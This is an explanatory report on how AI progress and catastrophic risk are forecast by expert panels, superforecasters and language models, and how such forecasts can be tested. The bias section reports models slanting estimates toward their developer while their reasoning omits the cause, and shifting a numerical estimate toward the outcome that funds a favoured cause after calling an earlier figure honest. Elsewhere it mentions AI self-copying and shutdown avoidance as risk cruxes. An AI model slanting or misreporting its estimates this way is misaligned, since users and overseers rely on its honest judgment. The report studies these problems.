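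The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they were more optimistic about technology in general, rather than because they knew more about AI. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

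Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no clear advantage over extending the trend. Anyone who runs a human or model panel on AI progress should therefore compare its forecasts with a trend line.

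Participants' short-run accuracy also didn't help in choosing between the long-run forecasts, because the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is a weak test because few of the questions were about AI. The tournament's question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) will provide more evidence when it resolves in 2030. It resolves positively if the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

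People do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close to the results. Those forecasts covered a single year, while the Olympiad forecast was for three years ahead.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

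The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Resolving the cruxes was expected to do little to close the gap either. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted such demonstrations because they had little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. But the institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical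 pair of participants.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, they put the chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being, at 30% and 40% respectively. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Their estimates of risk by 2100 therefore differed by a factor of more than 150 partly because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

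These gaps overstate the division among forecasters in general, because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly. Staff at the project's funder had also recommended some of the concerned participants. But the project shows that people can exchange reasons for weeks without herding or changing each other's minds. Lorenz and Fritz's model panels had the opposite problem, because the personas closed most of the gap between them after one summary.

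### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it collects monthly forecasts with written reasons from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Repeating questions lets the institute see how the same people change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI from the April and May 2026 survey wave. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.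 Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians of separate answers that may come from different people.

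LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact have risen. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, counting only the 264 people who took part in both the first wave and this one. The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model reached 3.1 hours on METR's test.

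In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alexander reports that AI solved one in 2026, which is early but consistent with the forecast.

The next wave was about harm. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI directly causes one, depending on how fast AI advances up to 2030.

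| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts disagreed about how dangerous AI is and about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything on this scale could happen. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

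To turn the table into a single forecast, a reader would need to know how likely each speed of progress is. LEAP's first report seemed to give these probabilities, but there was a problem with its wording.

### What the 23% meant

The first LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of progress when asked in 2030. A predicted vote share is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

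titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works through how far the two can diverge. Take a simpler example. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The expected share is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

so the right answer to the survey question is 17%, although the expert's probability is only 10%. Even this depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises squared errors, which makes the expected share the best answer, but if it penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 10%, the share in the likelier case.

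Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its descriptions of the three scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave the chance of rapid progress and others the share of votes, so the 23% can't be corrected. The institute changed the wording of its report to match the question.

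The institute had good reason to ask indirectly, since votes can be counted in 2030 but nobody can objectively score whether progress was "rapid". titotal recommends also asking panelists for the plain probability, which would show what they believe while keeping a question that can be scored. The AGI question has a milder version of the same problem. It does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date.

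### Two panels on particular harms

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. In a scenario without new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. The definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, and intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, so these figures are hard to compare with LEAP's, which sound far less alarming. The figures are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

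In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments. Most participants expected this ability after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already had it in April 2025.

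The risk has not necessarily risen fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports on a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models. The models helped less than most forecasters had expected. An analyst who raises every AI forecast to correct for past underestimates of test scores could therefore overestimate what people manage to do with language models, which is the input a risk model needs.

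### One question for 241 models

Kauk's survey is the broadest look at how language models answer questions about catastrophe. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked models from 33 developers how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The exact wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also gave a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access, and Kauk ran every reasoning setting five times.

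| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5 to 15.8% | 0 to 70% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the models' agreement, because each model's figure is an average of five runs while each researcher answered once. Based on Kauk's reliability figures, single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

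More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough proxy for ability, so more capable models may estimate a higher risk. But price is also correlated with a model's size, age and developer, and statistical adjustment can't fully separate these effects. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers.

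Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best estimate but raised the upper end of the interval. Compared with medium effort, the upper end was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

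The models chose loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88% of answers, a competitive race in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. The question may have encouraged this, because permanent disempowerment fits an AI takeover better than it fits a terrorist attack.

No comparable survey of models' dates for AGI appears to exist, but specialised forecasting systems have answered a few questions about the future of AI. When Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, discounted both numbers. He argued that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate, and that AI experts had forecast the course of AI better than superforecasters before. He also admitted that it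 looked bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they conflicted with his views. The systems' record on short-range questions and their agreement with each other do not settle who is right.

### Why do the models agree?

The narrow spread is less impressive if the 241 forecasters didn't reach it independently. Kauk doubts that they did, and suggests that the models mostly reflect an average of what people have written. Averages vary less than the opinions behind them, so the models could agree closely even if people don't. For example, if someone repeatedly averaged the answers of 25 randomly chosen researchers, the averages would have a standard deviation of 23.0/√25, or 4.6 points, the same as the spread among the models.

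The models' explanations give this account some support, since 18% of them include words such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters". The researchers' question and its results were also public before most of the models came out. However, the models' median is twice the researchers' median and well below the researchers' mean, so the models did not simply repeat the survey. They may have absorbed several polls, along with much commentary that treats 10% as a respectable middle position.

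Alignment training, the stage at which developers shape how a model behaves, could narrow the range further. Begin and colleagues found that learning from preferred answers made small models' errors more alike. A developer who rewards measured answers on controversial subjects will probably get fewer models that answer 0.1% or 70%. Kauk's data can't separate the effect of alignment training from that of the training text, but comparing the same model before and after alignment training would help.

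The remaining possibility is that the models' estimates reflect their own analysis. Kauk suggests that more capable systems might have better information about their own abilities, and that their estimates could come to depend partly on it. The higher estimates from expensive models and the closer agreement among new ones both fit that idea. But new models also share more training text, including more published estimates, which could also explain their agreement. If the answers came mainly from analysis, longer analysis should have noticeably changed at least some best guesses, but on average it mainly widened the intervals, mostly towards higher risk. Repetition of human opinion therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the agreement, although it doesn't obviously explain why expensive models gave higher estimates.

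The models' errors are correlated, so their agreement is not evidence that the risk is close to 10%. Adding another hundred models would make the average more stable but not much more accurate. A reader who gets "about 10%" from several chatbots could also wrongly conclude that researchers agree on that figure.

### Are models biased about AI?

Language models are examples of the technology they are forecasting, and the companies that make them have a stake in the answer. The best evidence of bias in their forecasts comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1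 Pro had a slight bias against Google.

The investment might have led a model to base its answer on the named company's own prospects, which would be a fair reason for the answer to differ. To avoid this, a second test had the user quote a tweet that criticised language models and happened to tag an AI company, then ask for the chance that any company would reach AGI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini again showed the opposite pattern. Claude's reasoning mostly did not mention the tag's influence.

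Many of these biases were small, and Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. But the AGI test is close to a real elicitation question, and it shows that a company's name can shift a forecast about AGI even when it has no bearing on the answer.

Another experiment in the same paper may matter more for estimates of risk. The user asked how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and said that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no bias, so about 90% of their answers fell on the side that funded the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. In one run where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude first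 estimated 54 million, then 48 million, which it called its honest answer, and ended at 36 million.

Telling a model that its estimate will determine how much money goes to AI safety has much the same structure as the giraffe bet. Nobody seems to have tested this case, but an analyst can easily leave such consequences out of the briefing.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about their own developers. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means maximum favouritism towards the developer. Because the test covered how models discuss companies, it gives only indirect evidence about their forecasts.

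Models can also be biased towards AI as a field. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, had 11 models estimate salaries that US employers had reported to the government. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI one, raised the estimates by about 10%, while the true difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. The bias was in the same direction for all 11 models. They also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programmes more than the number awarded by neighbouring computing programmes.

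This bias could push forecasts of catastrophe in either direction. Overrating AI's importance might lead a model to forecast powerful systems sooner and so estimate a higher risk, while a favorable bias toward AI might lead it to estimate a lower one. Kauk's median was above the researchers', so there is no obvious sign that models as a group understate the risk. But a bias that lowered every model's answer by five points would not change the spread, and nobody knows the true probability to compare the answers with.

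### From a poll to a panel

Kauk's survey was a poll, similar to the first round of a structured elicitation. Each model answered several times, alone and in a fresh context. The models received no evidence, saw no one else's reasons and never revised their answers. The question had no deadline, and it combined extinction with disempowerment, which some people would consider very different outcomes. The prompt also described four routes to catastrophe with vivid examples, taken from a separate paper on AI risks, so the models did not answer in quite the same setting as the researchers.

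*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) has the opposite weakness, with several rounds but no probabilities. Bertolotti and Mari gave GPT-4o-mini randomly assembled expert roles, each with a nationality, an education and a specialism. The simulated experts answered open questions, then rated statements from 1 to 5. A facilitator, played by the same model, used the average ratings to write new questions, and software removed those that were too similar. After five rounds, the main themes were geopolitical tension, economic inequality, regulation and ethics. Bertolotti and Mari repeated the study three times to see whether the results were similar, but the themes are too broad to be proven wrong.

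A structured version of Kauk's survey could ask separately about extinction and loss of control by 2030, 2050 and 2100, which would also allow consistency checks. It could use models from several developers and a prompt that doesn't name any company or mention what depends on the answer. Half of the panelists could receive a briefing that includes published surveys, and the other half the same briefing without them, to measure the surveys' influence. In the second round, panelists could see each other's reasons but not their numbers, while a control group reconsidered its answers alone. The analyst would publish the first-round estimates along with the final ones.

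Cost is not an obstacle, since Kauk's 3,330 queries came to about $35. The harder problem is that models have already seen surveys in their training data. LEAP could partly avoid this if the institute gave its next set of questions to a panel of models before publishing the experts' answers. The models could not have memorised those answers, and both panels would have the same definitions, deadlines and news up to the same month.

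## How can forecasts about AI be tested before the outcome is known?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, and for forecasts of catastrophes, even waiting would help little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%. The first has given a 90% probability to no catastrophe and the second 99%, so if none happens, the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then favour the second by 52 to 48. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the first by ten to one, but too late to be of use.

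Researchers have looked for partial tests of AI forecasts that they can run now. They can score forecasts of nearby outcomes, check whether a forecaster's answers contradict one another, or see how well the forecaster predicts other good forecasters' answers.

### Experiments, research ideas and benchmark scores

Machine-learning experiments are convenient for testing forecasts because they finish quickly and the result of a new one has not been published. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (October 2026) had three models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The three models then made the changes and trained the resulting systems. Five models predicted each new score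 from the old score, the idea for the change and the altered code. Of the 288 changes, 269 gave usable results.

Changes in the table are in units of the standard deviation (SD) of the actual changes on the same task. The last column is R² divided by the column before it.

| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Right direction | Average prediction per 1 SD of actual change | Average actual change per 1 SD predicted |
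|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because even the best one predicted only about 1.2 SD when the actual improvement was 2 SD. But any forecaster with incomplete information should underestimate them, since nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be the extreme ones. The last column is more useful to someone who has only the prediction. When Opus predicted an improvement of 1 SD, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8 SD, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. An analyst who scaled them up to correct the apparent underestimate would make them less accurate.

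The models can't have memorized these results, because nobody had run the experiments before, although they may have read about what worked in the original competitions. Their predictions were compared only with chance, so it is unclear how well experienced engineers would have done. Performance also varied a lot by task. Opus's predictions explained 94% of the variance for detecting toxic comments and 39% for identifying dog breeds.

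Language models have been compared with human experts on a related task, choosing the better of two research ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a search tool for older papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right on 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample is small.

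Leading models without this training scored around 50%. Random guessing would score 25%, because Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas.

Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training cut-off, and the search tool returned only papers from before it. A system could still do well by picking the newer idea, because authors usually report that their own method won. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. They also tested the system on 35 ideas that other researchers had carried out but never published, where neither memory nor picking the newer idea could help much. Accuracy was 63.6%, well below the 77% on the test pairs, though 35 ideas are too few for a precise estimate.

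*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on results from public leaderboards, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the better idea in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The main test covered the same years as the training data, which protects less well against recall, but the paper reports that the skill carried over to later papers in other fields. In both studies, training on past outcomes made a large difference, but questions like whether AI causes a catastrophe have no past outcomes to train on.

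For forecasts of AI progress, the most relevant evidence is about systems unfamiliar to the language models. In November 2026, Shan, Yang and Zhao asked language models what share of a benchmark's questions a named AI system would answer correctly (*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, 2026). Given two systems that were already known when the models were trained, three leading models picked the higher scorer 77 to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for always picking the newer system. The table shows how this advantage changed, with 90% intervals where the paper gives them. The rows use different sets of systems, so comparisons between them are rough.

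| What the model had to rank | Advantage over picking the newer system (points) |
|---|---|
| Three leading models, systems from before their cut-offs | 13 to 16 |
| Opus 5.5, systems from after its cut-off | 8 (5 to 12) |
| Opus 5.5, benchmarks from after its cut-off | 2 (−1 to 6) |
| GPT-4.1, systems from before its cut-off | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, systems from after its cut-off | −4 |

Lost familiarity doesn't explain the whole decline, because the newer systems were also harder to rank. A simple regression on the systems' names, developers and release dates did worse on them too. But Opus beat that regression by only about 3 points on the newer systems, and the interval for the difference reached zero. Published scores on other benchmarks predicted the newer systems' order best, ranking 83% of pairs correctly.

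Park and colleagues found no such decline. GPT-5's average error, about 15 points, was almost the same on papers from 2025, after its cut-off, as on earlier ones. But its forecasts were always about GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which its training data could have covered extensively. Predicting how hard a new test will be for a familiar system seems easier than ranking unfamiliar ones.

### Do the answers fit together?

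A consistency test needs no outcomes at all. AGI by 2035 implies AGI by 2040, so the probability of the first can't exceed that of the second. The probability of a catastrophe must also equal the sum over the conditions under which it could happen:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(catastrophe if AGI by 2040) + P(no AGI by 2040) × P(catastrophe if no AGI by 2040)

The second column of this table is an invented set of answers that breaks both rules.

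| Question | Panel's answer | Repair that changes the overall risk | Repair that changes the conditional risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 40% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| AGI by 2040 | 35% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Catastrophe if AGI by 2040 | 12% | 12% | 17.1% |
| Catastrophe if no AGI by 2040 | 4% | 4% | 5.7% |
| Catastrophe overall | 10% | 7% | 10% |

An analyst can first reconcile the two answers about AGI dates by moving them equally until they meet. The conditional answers then imply a catastrophe risk of 0.375 × 12% + 0.625 × 4% = 7%, but the overall figure is 10%. The analyst can either lower the overall figure to 7% or multiply both conditional figures by 10/7. Both repairs make the answers consistent, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer either.

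One way to measure an inconsistency is to treat the probabilities as prices for bets. If the panel gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a 35% chance that it arrives by 2040, a trader could sell the panel a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, for 40 cents, and buy from it a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040, for 35 cents. The trader keeps the 5-cent difference whatever happens, because the second bet pays out whenever the first does, and gains another dollar if AGI arrives between the two dates. Economists call such a guaranteed profit a Dutch book. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. Andrews also points out that a model can pass this test and still give terrible probabilities.

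Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this idea to test 15 models. They divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked, in separate conversations, about each of the 14 events those ranges can form. They measured inconsistency as the guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which is also the most that any answer would have to change to make the whole set consistent. For the AGI dates above, it is 2.5 percentage points. The most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.2 points, and the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 19.9.

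Small changes to the prompt affected consistency. Adding that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%" made GPT-OSS-120B's answers much less consistent, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning had some effect. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the inconsistency almost vanished. An analyst testing a panel should therefore ask the questions separately, because a model given all of them together can make its answers consistent without reasoning any better about the subject.

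The method also works for distant dates. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and its inconsistency was between 0.7 and 0.8 points for each date. This was higher than for the next day's return but did not grow between two and ten years.

Researchers disagree about how often language models give logically inconsistent forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested questions reliably. But when Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about an event and its opposite separately, the two probabilities typically summed to about 22 points above or below 100%. The model searched and reasoned separately for each question, which may explain the inconsistency.

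### Does consistency go with accuracy?

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the rank correlation between consistency and the Brier score was 0.91, although the Brier scores were close together, from 0.197 to 0.216. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten separate rules on an older set of models and got more mixed results. The table gives the correlation between violations of a rule and the Brier score, so a positive figure means less consistent models forecast worse.

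| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The rule about conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy, which is encouraging because forecasts of AI risk rely heavily on such probabilities. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% was a weak guide because a model that answers 50% to everything passes it. Better models are probably more consistent and more accurate for the same reasons, so making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

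Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent under the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably under other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate. The team also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

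Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a small model to read all the related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. They compared it with simpler methods on ForecastBench questions from after the model's release.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on nested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
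| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Smallest adjustment that restores consistency | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction and still made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction is therefore most useful as a sign that someone should reread the reasons for both answers. The trained model had also learned from questions with known outcomes, so it may not repair contradictions correctly in forecasts about 2100.

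### Rewarding agreement

When no outcome is available, an analyst can reward forecasters for predicting one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) develops the method of that name for questions that nobody can resolve. The analyst splits accurate forecasters into two groups and gives each forecaster a larger reward the closer their answer is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to research it carefully too.

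To test whether this reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. They randomly assigned each person to one of three rules for winning a $100 bonus. The table shows how far each median error was above or below the control group's average, in units of that group's spread, so more negative numbers are better.

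| Basis for the bonus | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcome for central estimates, but slightly worse for whole ranges (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to work carefully on questions about the coming month, but much weaker evidence about questions where the superforecasters themselves may be badly wrong.

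The method also has a known weakness, which Karger and colleagues illustrate with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three win the prize if they all answer 100 million after a quick search, or if they all answer 500 million after serious modelling, but anyone who does the modelling alone loses. A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that the others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

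That remedy fails for a panel of language models, because fifty copies of one model are likely to miss the same source. The incentive to repeat the consensus is also stronger. For example, a model's own analysis might point to a 25% chance of catastrophe when it has learned that other models usually answer about 10%, the median in Kauk's survey. A squared penalty would be 15² = 225 for answering 25% and zero for answering 10%. If a developer used this score in training, the model would learn to give the familiar answer instead of the one its analysis supports. High agreement scores would then indicate that the models can reproduce the consensus, which requires no knowledge of the risk.

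Agreement scoring is safer when the other group consists of human experts whose answers are still unpublished. Even then, it rewards a model for predicting the experts' mistakes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes the method for existential risk and argues that it would be worth having even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, which is a much more modest aim than validating a forecast for 2100.

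### Early indicators

Another approach is to split a question about the distant future into questions that resolve sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction from AI by 2100. They asked which earlier events would most change the participants' minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

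In a small tree with invented numbers, a panel gives a 40% chance that AI does most AI research by 2032. If it does, the panel puts the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident by 2035 at 30%. If it does not, the panel puts that chance at 10%.

| AI does most AI research by 2032 | Serious incident by 2035 | Chance of this path | Catastrophe by 2100 on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
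| Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | 20% | 2.40% |
| Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | 5% | 1.40% |
| No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 8% | 0.48% |
| No | No | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 1% | 0.54% |

The contributions add up to a 4.8% chance of catastrophe. If AI is doing most AI research by 2032, the forecast should rise to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. If it isn't, the forecast should fall to 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%. The analyst can compare the figure that applies with the panel's actual forecast in 2032. Other news would have to explain a large difference.

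The answer to one early question usually leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. In this tree, learning what happens by 2032 would reduce the variance of the catastrophe question by about 3% on average. McCaslin and colleagues found something similar using their own measure of how informative a question is, where a score of 100% means the answer would settle the matter. Their best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and governments respond ineffectively, scored 6.3%. Even so, among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The exact ratio is unreliable because only eight people rated the questions and the probabilities were so small.

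The branches also describe what an event would indicate, which can differ from what it would cause. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate during a pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths in places with a mandate, even if masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose one when deaths are high. Similarly, a tree could show a higher risk of catastrophe under strict AI laws if governments pass them only after a frightening incident. That association would not be a reason to oppose the laws.

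### Passing every test

Suppose a second panel agrees with every number in the tree except the chances of catastrophe on the four paths, which it puts four times as high, at 80%, 20%, 32% and 4%. Its overall forecast is 19.3% instead of 4.8%. Both panels are consistent. They will get the same scores for their forecasts about AI research in 2032 and incidents in 2035, and they could be equally good at predicting experiments and benchmark scores. Both could also do well on a test of agreement if each belongs to a group of forecasters who share its views.

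The tests are still worth running because a failure is informative. If a panel can't rank new AI systems more accurately than sorting them by release date would, its forecasts about the systems of 2032 deserve little trust. A panel that gives AGI by 2035 a higher probability than AGI by 2040 has certainly made a mistake. If a panel passes, there is more reason to trust its forecasts for the early branches, where the questions are closest to the skills it has shown. But there is still no good reason to prefer the probabilities of catastrophe it gives for the four paths to another panel's.

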